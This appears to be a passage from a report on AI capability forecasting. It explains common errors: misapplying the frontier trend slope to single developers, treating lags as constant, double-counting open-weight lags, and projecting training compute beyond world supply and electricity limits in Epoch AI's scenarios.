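The slope of the frontier trend often predicts an individual developer's progress poorly. Extrapolating from Mistral Medium 3 with a slope of 14 gives a score of 149 by April 2026, but Medium 3.5 scored 142.5. The same slope would have been too low for OpenAI's smallest models.

Treating a lag as constant can cause errors of similar size. In July 2026, a forecaster who assumed that ChatGPT's free default model would stay 13 months behind the frontier would have expected the next default to score about 147.5, but that model, Luna, scored 156.2. Lags for the systems people use depend on companies' product decisions, which can change suddenly.

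A forecaster can easily count a lag twice. Someone who starts from Kimi K3's own score of 157.3 and adds 14 points a year reaches 175 in October 2027. That date is already a forecast for open-weight models, so adding the four-month open-weight lag would wrongly push it to February 2028. The October date is a useful check on the table's July date. The two differ mainly because Fable 5.2's jump raises the frontier-based forecast but doesn't affect Kimi K3's score. A forecaster can make the same mistake with firms. If a survey finds that their systems are 24 months behind the best model, those 24 months already include any wait for an open-weight version.

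Forecasters can also extend the growth in leading developers' compute past the world's supply, which those developers could reach in less than three and a half years. A forecast for a single training run can exceed that supply less obviously, because other developers are training models too. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI expects all training runs together to use about five times as much compute as the largest one. It found that together they would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so it cut the assumed cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

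Even after a similar cut, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, about seven times the roughly 100 gigawatts Epoch AI expects to be available for all AI in 2030. Epoch AI calls the scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems too optimistic given that gap.
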